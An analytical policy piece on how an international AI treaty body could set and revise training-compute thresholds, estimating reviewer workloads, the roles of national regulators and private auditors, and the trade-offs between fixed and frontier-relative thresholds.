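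Developers run far more experiments of this size than they release models. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes sixteen H100 chips about a week. If OpenAI used 1% of its capacity at the end of 2025 for such experiments, it would start about 1,100 a week, or 57,000 a year. At two working days per approval, these would occupy about 570 reviewers. The treaty requires approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

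A treaty this strict would presumably reduce such research, but the example shows that inspectors could not study each run. They could instead approve whole classes of experiments and use software to compare each run's code with the treaty's list of permitted methods. People would then examine only the code that did not match.

Finding undeclared runs is a separate job. Belfield cites a proposal for auditors to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. The method would let a small team check many chips remotely and visit only the sites that looked suspicious.

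AI Futures proposes a different way to enforce a temporary pause in the United States, by requiring companies to spend all their compute on answering users' requests. Auditors inside a company would only have to check how it uses its chips, without judging whether each experiment is dangerous. Their workload would grow with the number of companies and data centres, so it would change little if developers wanted to train more models. However, the requirement would stop safety research that needs training runs, and AI Futures sees the pause as a stopgap.

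### Tuned versions and unreleased runs

Both forecasts leave out repeat reviews of tuned versions, which could add a great deal to the workload. Kumar and Manning warn that rules could also apply to companies that only build software around a model.

If developers made three tuned versions of each new model above 10^26 FLOP, the 34 new models in 2028 would have 102 tuned versions. If each version took 100 days to review, a quarter of the effort of a first review, the body would need 51 more reviewers, raising the middle case from 78 to 129. Repeating only the tests that a change was likely to affect, at 25 days per version, would reduce the number of extra reviewers to about 13.

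A treaty could exempt tuned versions to save this work, but developers now gain much of a model's capability after pre-training, so the model people use would differ in important ways from the one the body approved. A more sensible rule would require a new review only when post-training exceeded a set amount of compute or the model's test scores rose sharply.

The forecasts also miss models that developers train but never release. A licence required before training would have to cover these runs, because nobody knows in advance which models will be released. If one in five licensed runs ended without a release, 34 released models would mean about 43 applications. The ten review teams in the earlier example could decide only 40 a year, so their backlog would keep growing.

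### What national regulators and private auditors could do

The body would need fewer reviewers if it checked national regulators' work instead of doing every review itself. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency along these lines, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to harmonise and monitor national rules. Its workload would depend largely on the number of countries.

Suppose that ten countries have developers above 10^26 FLOP in 2028 and that auditing each national regulator takes 200 working days a year. The international body would need ten reviewers for the audits. If it also repeated one in five of the 34 first reviews, it would need about 14 more, for a total of 24, compared with 78 in the middle case if it did everything itself. National regulators would still need staff for their own reviews, so the saving would be in the international budget, not in governments'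 total spending.

In the EU, a central office supervises the makers of general-purpose models, and national authorities check most AI systems built with those models once the systems are released. An international body could likewise review the few most powerful models and leave their everyday uses to national regulators.

Governments already run some evaluations jointly. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. According to the institute, an international network of government evaluators met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practices. These would make it easier for one country to accept another's results.

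Closed models are harder to share. NIST says that developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and that its agreements allow testing in classified environments. A developer or government that accepts this at home may refuse to give a rival country's evaluators the same access.

The evaluators' independence also matters. According to ABC News, the US centre has no permanent director, and two former officials said it had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. China would have little reason to accept the centre's verdict on an American model, and the United States would be just as wary of a Chinese regulator's verdict on a Chinese model. Developers in these two countries make most of the models the treaty would cover, so relying on national regulators might save the international body little work.

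Private auditors could take over part of the testing. A draft US bill, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license independent organisations to audit models. Developers would have to hire one but would not have to follow its recommendations. AI Futures proposes that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government then enforce a limit, such as a 1% chance per month of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It considers this the best option if regulators can carry it out well, but warns that such judgements are subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse them.

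If private auditors did the reviews, the international body would mainly check the auditors. It would still have to repeat some of their tests, because a company paid by a developer has a reason to be lenient. If it repeated one in ten of the 34 first reviews in 2028, it would need about seven reviewers at the middle effort level, plus staff to license the auditors and investigate complaints.

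## Fixed, rising and frontier-relative thresholds

The workload estimates assume a fixed threshold. Drafters could instead raise it on a published schedule, or define it as a fraction of the largest training run so far, so that it rises with the frontier. A fixed threshold covers every model that reaches a given amount of compute, whereas a rising one still covers the leading developers but no longer covers those who fall behind.

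### How a fixed threshold ages

In February 2025, Grok-3 became the first model known to exceed 10^26 FLOP, so that threshold was then at the frontier. Epoch AI expects 10^26 FLOP to be about average for a notable model by 2030. Grok-3's training compute would then be less than 0.2% of that used by the largest run in the median scenario.

The next table uses the formula that approximates Kumar and Manning's forecast to show how fast this change happens. It counts all models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of each year and how many of them are within a factor of ten of the largest run.

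| End of year | Largest run (FLOP) | Models above 10^26 | Within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.9×10^26 | 7 | 7 |
| 2026 | 1.2×10^27 | 22 | 20 |
| 2027 | 4.9×10^27 | 47 | 20 |
| 2028 | 2.0×10^28 | 81 | 20 |

By the end of 2028, three quarters of the covered models would be less than a tenth the size of the largest one. If a body reviewed every new model above 10^26, more than half of its first reviews that year would be of models well behind the frontier.

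So far the 10^26 FLOP threshold has fallen behind the frontier more slowly than this. The largest publicly known run is still Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. If no larger run exists, every model above 10^26 is within about a factor of five of the frontier. The EU's threshold of 10^25 has fallen much further behind, to about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute.

Raising a fixed threshold tenfold would delay the growth in the yearly count by about 20 months if the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, and by two and a half years if it grows 2.5-fold.

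### Counting models near the frontier

Kumar and Manning also forecast the effect of thresholds tied to the largest model. In their example, a regulator checks how much compute the largest existing model took to train, then applies extra reporting duties to any model trained over the next three months with at least a tenth as much. The table gives their median forecast of the number of new models covered each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

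| Threshold as a share of the largest run | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% (half an order of magnitude below) | 6 (3 to 14) | 7 (2 to 16) | 8 (3 to 15) | 8 (3 to 17) |
| 10% (one order below) | 14 (7 to 25) | 15 (6 to 29) | 16 (7 to 31) | 15 (7 to 35) |
| 3.2% (one and a half orders below) | 20 (12 to 39) | 22 (11 to 46) | 24 (11 to 50) | 23 (11 to 55) |

The medians hardly change from year to year, whereas the yearly number of new models above a fixed 10^26 FLOP rises from 7 to 34 over the same period. The approximation formula explains why. If the threshold is a fraction f of the largest run, and s is the largest model share, then:

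new models a year ≈ ln(1/f) / s

The formula does not include the year or the size of the largest run. With a share of 0.158, it gives 7, 15 and 22 models for the three rows.

The count therefore depends on the share of a year's training compute that goes to the largest model. For 2024, Kumar and Manning's median is 31 models within one order of magnitude, about twice their medians for later years, because they estimate that GPT-4o, the year's largest model, used only about a tenth of all training compute. Uncertainty about this share also accounts for most of the width of the later intervals. They draw the share at random from a distribution between 5% and 50%, and 90% of the draws fall between about 7% and 37%. The formula gives 34 models for a 7% share and 6 for a 37% share, almost exactly the limits of their interval for the middle row.

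The historical counts vary more from year to year than the forecast medians. Kumar and Manning count 7 models within one order of magnitude of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The average is 13, close to the forecast, but a body staffed to review 13 models a year would have had only about half that many in 2020, then six more than it could handle in 2021.

Epoch AI's figures are lower. Its median scenario has 11 models near the frontier in 2030, which implies about 7 in 2026 and 9 in 2028. Epoch AI fits its trend to a period that starts in 2010, when few developers trained large models. Seven to nine models is near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval, so a regulator that planned for 15 reviews a year would more likely have spare staff than a backlog.

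### Choosing the threshold from the number of reviews

A treaty body could start from the number of models it can review and work backwards. Solving the formula for the threshold gives:

threshold = largest run × e^(−s × N)

N is the number of new models the body wants to cover each year. If N is 15 and the share is 0.158, the exponent is −2.37 and the threshold is about 9% of the largest run.

| Reviews a year | Threshold as a share of the largest run |
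|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 15 | 9% |
| 20 | 4% |
| 30 | 0.9% |

Each additional five reviews requires cutting the threshold to a little less than half its previous level. The results are sensitive to the largest model share, which nobody can observe directly. At the 9% threshold, the body would receive 24 models if the share were 10%, 12 if it were 20% and 6 if it were 37%, the share in 2023.

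To hold the number at 15, the threshold must rise as fast as the frontier. On Kumar and Manning's approximate path, it would be 1.1×10^26 FLOP in 2026, 4.6×10^26 in 2027 and 1.9×10^27 in 2028. The table shows how many new models these thresholds would cover if negotiators wrote them into a treaty and the frontier then grew at a different rate from 2026 onwards.

| Yearly growth of the largest run | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
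|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| 2.5-fold | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| 4.1-fold (as assumed) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 5-fold | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| 6.3-fold | 15 | 18 | 20 |

If frontier compute grows more slowly than expected, the threshold could overtake the frontier and leave the treaty with nothing to cover. This is more serious than faster growth, which would add a few reviews a year. It is also a real possibility, since the largest publicly known training run did not change between July 2025 and September 2026. If Grok 4 is still the largest, the 2026 threshold in the schedule is already 22% of the frontier and would cover nine or ten new models instead of 15.

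A frontier-relative threshold avoids this risk because it moves only when somebody trains a larger model. But the body would need to know the size of the largest run, and the leading developers have stopped publishing the details that outsiders use to estimate it. The body would review 8 models a year if its estimate were three times too high and 22 if it were three times too low. Developers could report their totals in confidence, but publishing the threshold would reveal the leader's total to its competitors, who could divide the threshold by 9%.

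A single very large run could also distort the rule. If one developer trained a model 11 times larger than any before it, a threshold at 9% would rise above every earlier model, and other developers could match the previous frontier without a review. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that regulators could instead follow the trend in frontier models' combined compute, which one outlier would affect less.

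New models also cross the threshold at a faster rate the longer it goes without adjustment. If the body set it at 9% of the largest run in January and kept that compute figure while the frontier grew 4.1-fold, new models would be crossing it at a rate of 24 a year by December. With an adjustment every six months, the rate would reach only 19. Erben and colleagues recommend reviews twice a year and suggest that each should allow for a doubling of training compute before the next.

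### Why a ban cannot follow the frontier

If a treaty banned all training runs above a tenth of the largest so far, nobody could legally train a new largest model. The threshold would therefore stay at a tenth of the largest run before the ban took effect, unless an exempted run, or a secret one that inspectors later discovered, raised it.

The same thing would happen more slowly under the two plans that combine a licence with a ban at 10^27 FLOP. A licence threshold at 9% of the largest run would stop rising at about 9×10^25 FLOP once developers reached the ban. Frontier-relative thresholds are therefore useful mainly for notices and licences, and only while the treaty allows the frontier to grow.

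### Arguments for raising the threshold

A threshold that rises with the frontier keeps the number of reviews within the body's capacity. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. Their example threshold, one order of magnitude below the largest known run, would add about 15 new models a year.

They argue that the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and they recommend raising it to 10^26. They expected that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 by 2026, though their projections for three dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. Trends in known releases suggest about 67 by November 2026. Their concern about capacity may still prove right, but later than they expected.

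Rising thresholds also spare smaller developers. By the time a university or start-up can afford 10^26 FLOP, the leading companies may be using a hundred times as much, and regulators will have examined many models of that size. Belfield wrote in 2024 that governments intended to raise the 10^26 FLOP threshold then in use, so that it would affect only a small number of frontier systems.

Society may also adapt to a given level of capability. Erben and colleagues point out that people can use other AI models to defend against a once-dangerous model, or build resilience to the harm it could do. For example, a model that finds software flaws is a greater threat before defenders have used similar models to repair their systems. Not every risk declines this way, and Erben and colleagues concede that researchers poorly understand how capability relates to systemic risk.

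According to Kumar and Manning, the choice of threshold depends on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute used to train it or from its position relative to the frontier. A regulator who wants early warning of new abilities needs to see only the largest models, since new abilities usually appear there first, but one who wants to keep a particular ability out of the wrong hands needs to cover every model that has it.

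### Arguments for a fixed threshold

The case for a fixed threshold rests on dangers that don't depend on how a model compares with others. For example, a model's ability to help somebody design a pathogen does not fall when someone else trains a larger model. Better algorithms strengthen this case because they make models trained with the same amount of compute more capable.

If algorithmic progress is 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, the rates Epoch AI cites, a model trained in 2028 with 4.6×10^26 FLOP would be as capable as one trained in 2025 with 6 to 150 times as much compute. Grok-3 was trained with the same 4.6×10^26 FLOP. Under the schedule for 15 reviews a year, the 2028 model would be well below that year's threshold of 1.9×10^27 FLOP and would need no licence.

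Even a fixed threshold lets capability grow unchecked below it. To keep covering the same capability, the threshold would have to fall each year at the rate of algorithmic progress. The next table compares the designs, using the approximation formula and the same frontier path for each.

| Design | Threshold in 2026 (FLOP) | Threshold in 2028 (FLOP) | New models covered in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
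| 9% of the largest run | 1.1×10^26 | 1.9×10^27 | 15 |
| Fixed | 10^26 | 10^26 | 34 |
| Constant capability, 1.8-fold progress | 10^26 | 3.1×10^25 | 41 |
| Constant capability, 5.3-fold progress | 10^26 | 3.6×10^24 | 55 |

The last two counts are probably too low, because the formula has missed many models at thresholds far below the frontier. The threshold that holds capability constant is also very uncertain, since the slow and fast estimates of algorithmic progress give values almost a factor of nine apart after only two years.

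A falling threshold would also have the drawback of covering old models that are less capable than their compute suggests because developers trained them with less efficient methods. Erben and colleagues note that excluding these models might require an extra rule based on development date. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, and would prefer other ways to deal with capabilities that come to need less compute.

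In the EU, the European Commission can already designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, according to its *Article 51* page. A designation can cover a dangerous model that used little compute, but it requires evidence of what the model can do, which usually comes only after training. It therefore could not replace a treaty licence that developers must obtain before they start training.

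### Whether the largest models keep their advantage

Rising thresholds rely on the assumption that models well behind the frontier are also much less capable. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that this capability gap will close for "meek" models, meaning those trained or run on a limited budget.

The argument uses a scaling law for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

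loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the loss above 1.7, so later increases lower the loss by less. Going from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP lowers it by 0.030, while going from 10^28 to 10^29 lowers it by 0.015. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would therefore mean a smaller difference in loss between a model at the threshold and the largest model as the largest run grew.

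Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader whose spending starts at the same level and grows about 3.6-fold a year. For both, hardware becomes 1.4 times cheaper per FLOP and algorithms become 2.8 times more efficient each year. With these values, the difference in loss between their models rises for a little over three years, peaks at about 0.20 and then shrinks. After ten years it is about 0.09, although the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much.

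The gap closes sooner for people who only want to use a model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the effective size of the model a user can run for a fixed price grows ninefold a year, and a user who can afford to run the largest existing model is no longer at a disadvantage.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a rising threshold would leave a growing number of models outside the treaty that are almost as capable as those inside it. Their argument also counts against fixed thresholds, because capable models would eventually need less compute than any threshold a treaty body could enforce. They conclude that governments would need far more capacity to monitor AI, or would have to regulate something other than compute, such as data, algorithms or research breakthroughs. They describe the years when large developers have a big lead as a "governance window", in which targeted rules can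 work and trusted organisations can learn to make powerful models safe before everybody has them.

The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap in scores between models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens and the best models at any price had narrowed quickly on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For training, they had to use parameter count as a rough substitute for compute. The advantage of larger models appeared constant or growing, but Gundlach and colleagues call those data inconclusive.

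A small difference in loss can also matter a great deal, because small advantages compound on tasks with several steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a five-step task 33% of the time, while one that gets each step right 70% of the time completes it 17% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader's advantage lasts longer as the number of steps grows. By their formula, an ideal observer would need about 13 tokens of text to tell which of two models predicts it better when the gap is widest, and only about 30 after ten years.

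The scaling law also describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning and on data generated by other models, which can teach abilities not found in that text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their conclusion holds in these cases. It also may not hold in direct competition, where one side can look for situations that its opponent handles badly. For instance, a cyber attacker needs only one flaw that the defender's model has missed.

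These objections weaken the claim that the largest models will lose their advantage. But smaller models may still be unsafe even if the largest ones stay ahead, so fixed thresholds still have a purpose.

### Using both kinds of threshold

A treaty could require a notice above a fixed threshold and a full review above a frontier-relative one. If notices started at 10^25 FLOP and reviews at 9% of the largest run's compute, Kumar and Manning's medians imply that the treaty body would receive about 48 notices and carry out about 15 reviews in 2028. It could also review any of the other 33 models if the notice or later evidence raised concerns. Kumar and Manning similarly mention that governments could reduce the burden on less risky models while adding staff.

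A developer below the review threshold would have less reason to test its model thoroughly, but the body would at least know that the model existed, which it would not under a rising threshold alone.

### Powers to revise existing thresholds

Article 51 of the EU AI Act already requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without passing a new one. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. Better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same compute, which favours lowering the threshold, while cheaper hardware brings more developers above it, which favours raising it. Ansari notes that the act provides no formula for automatic adjustment.

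Most of the pressure to use the power has come from those who want a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for an increase to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, as well as a way for developers to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

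Recommendations on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page include exploring thresholds based on capability instead of compute, and having the Commission state that the extra duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. Such a statement would reduce the work for developers behind the frontier without changing the threshold.

By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although dozens of models were about to cross it and experts and EU governments had urged an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). As of October 2026, no delegated act changing the figure is publicly known.

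The United States has not tested such a power either. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security could have raised or lowered the 10^26 threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework, as Kumar and Manning point out, but the department decided within months to rescind the framework.

In the EU, one institution can change the threshold alone but has not yet done so. Amending a treaty would require rival states to agree, so the default written into the text would probably last. Any state that benefits from wide coverage could block an increase to a fixed threshold, and any state that benefits from automatic increases could block an attempt to stop them.

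The United States and China would have different interests in this choice. Because all known developers above 10^26 FLOP are American, a threshold that rose with the frontier would place most of the duties on American companies, at least at first. A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would also cover several Chinese developers. American negotiators could therefore prefer a fixed threshold to get more equal treatment, even though American companies would have to submit more models.
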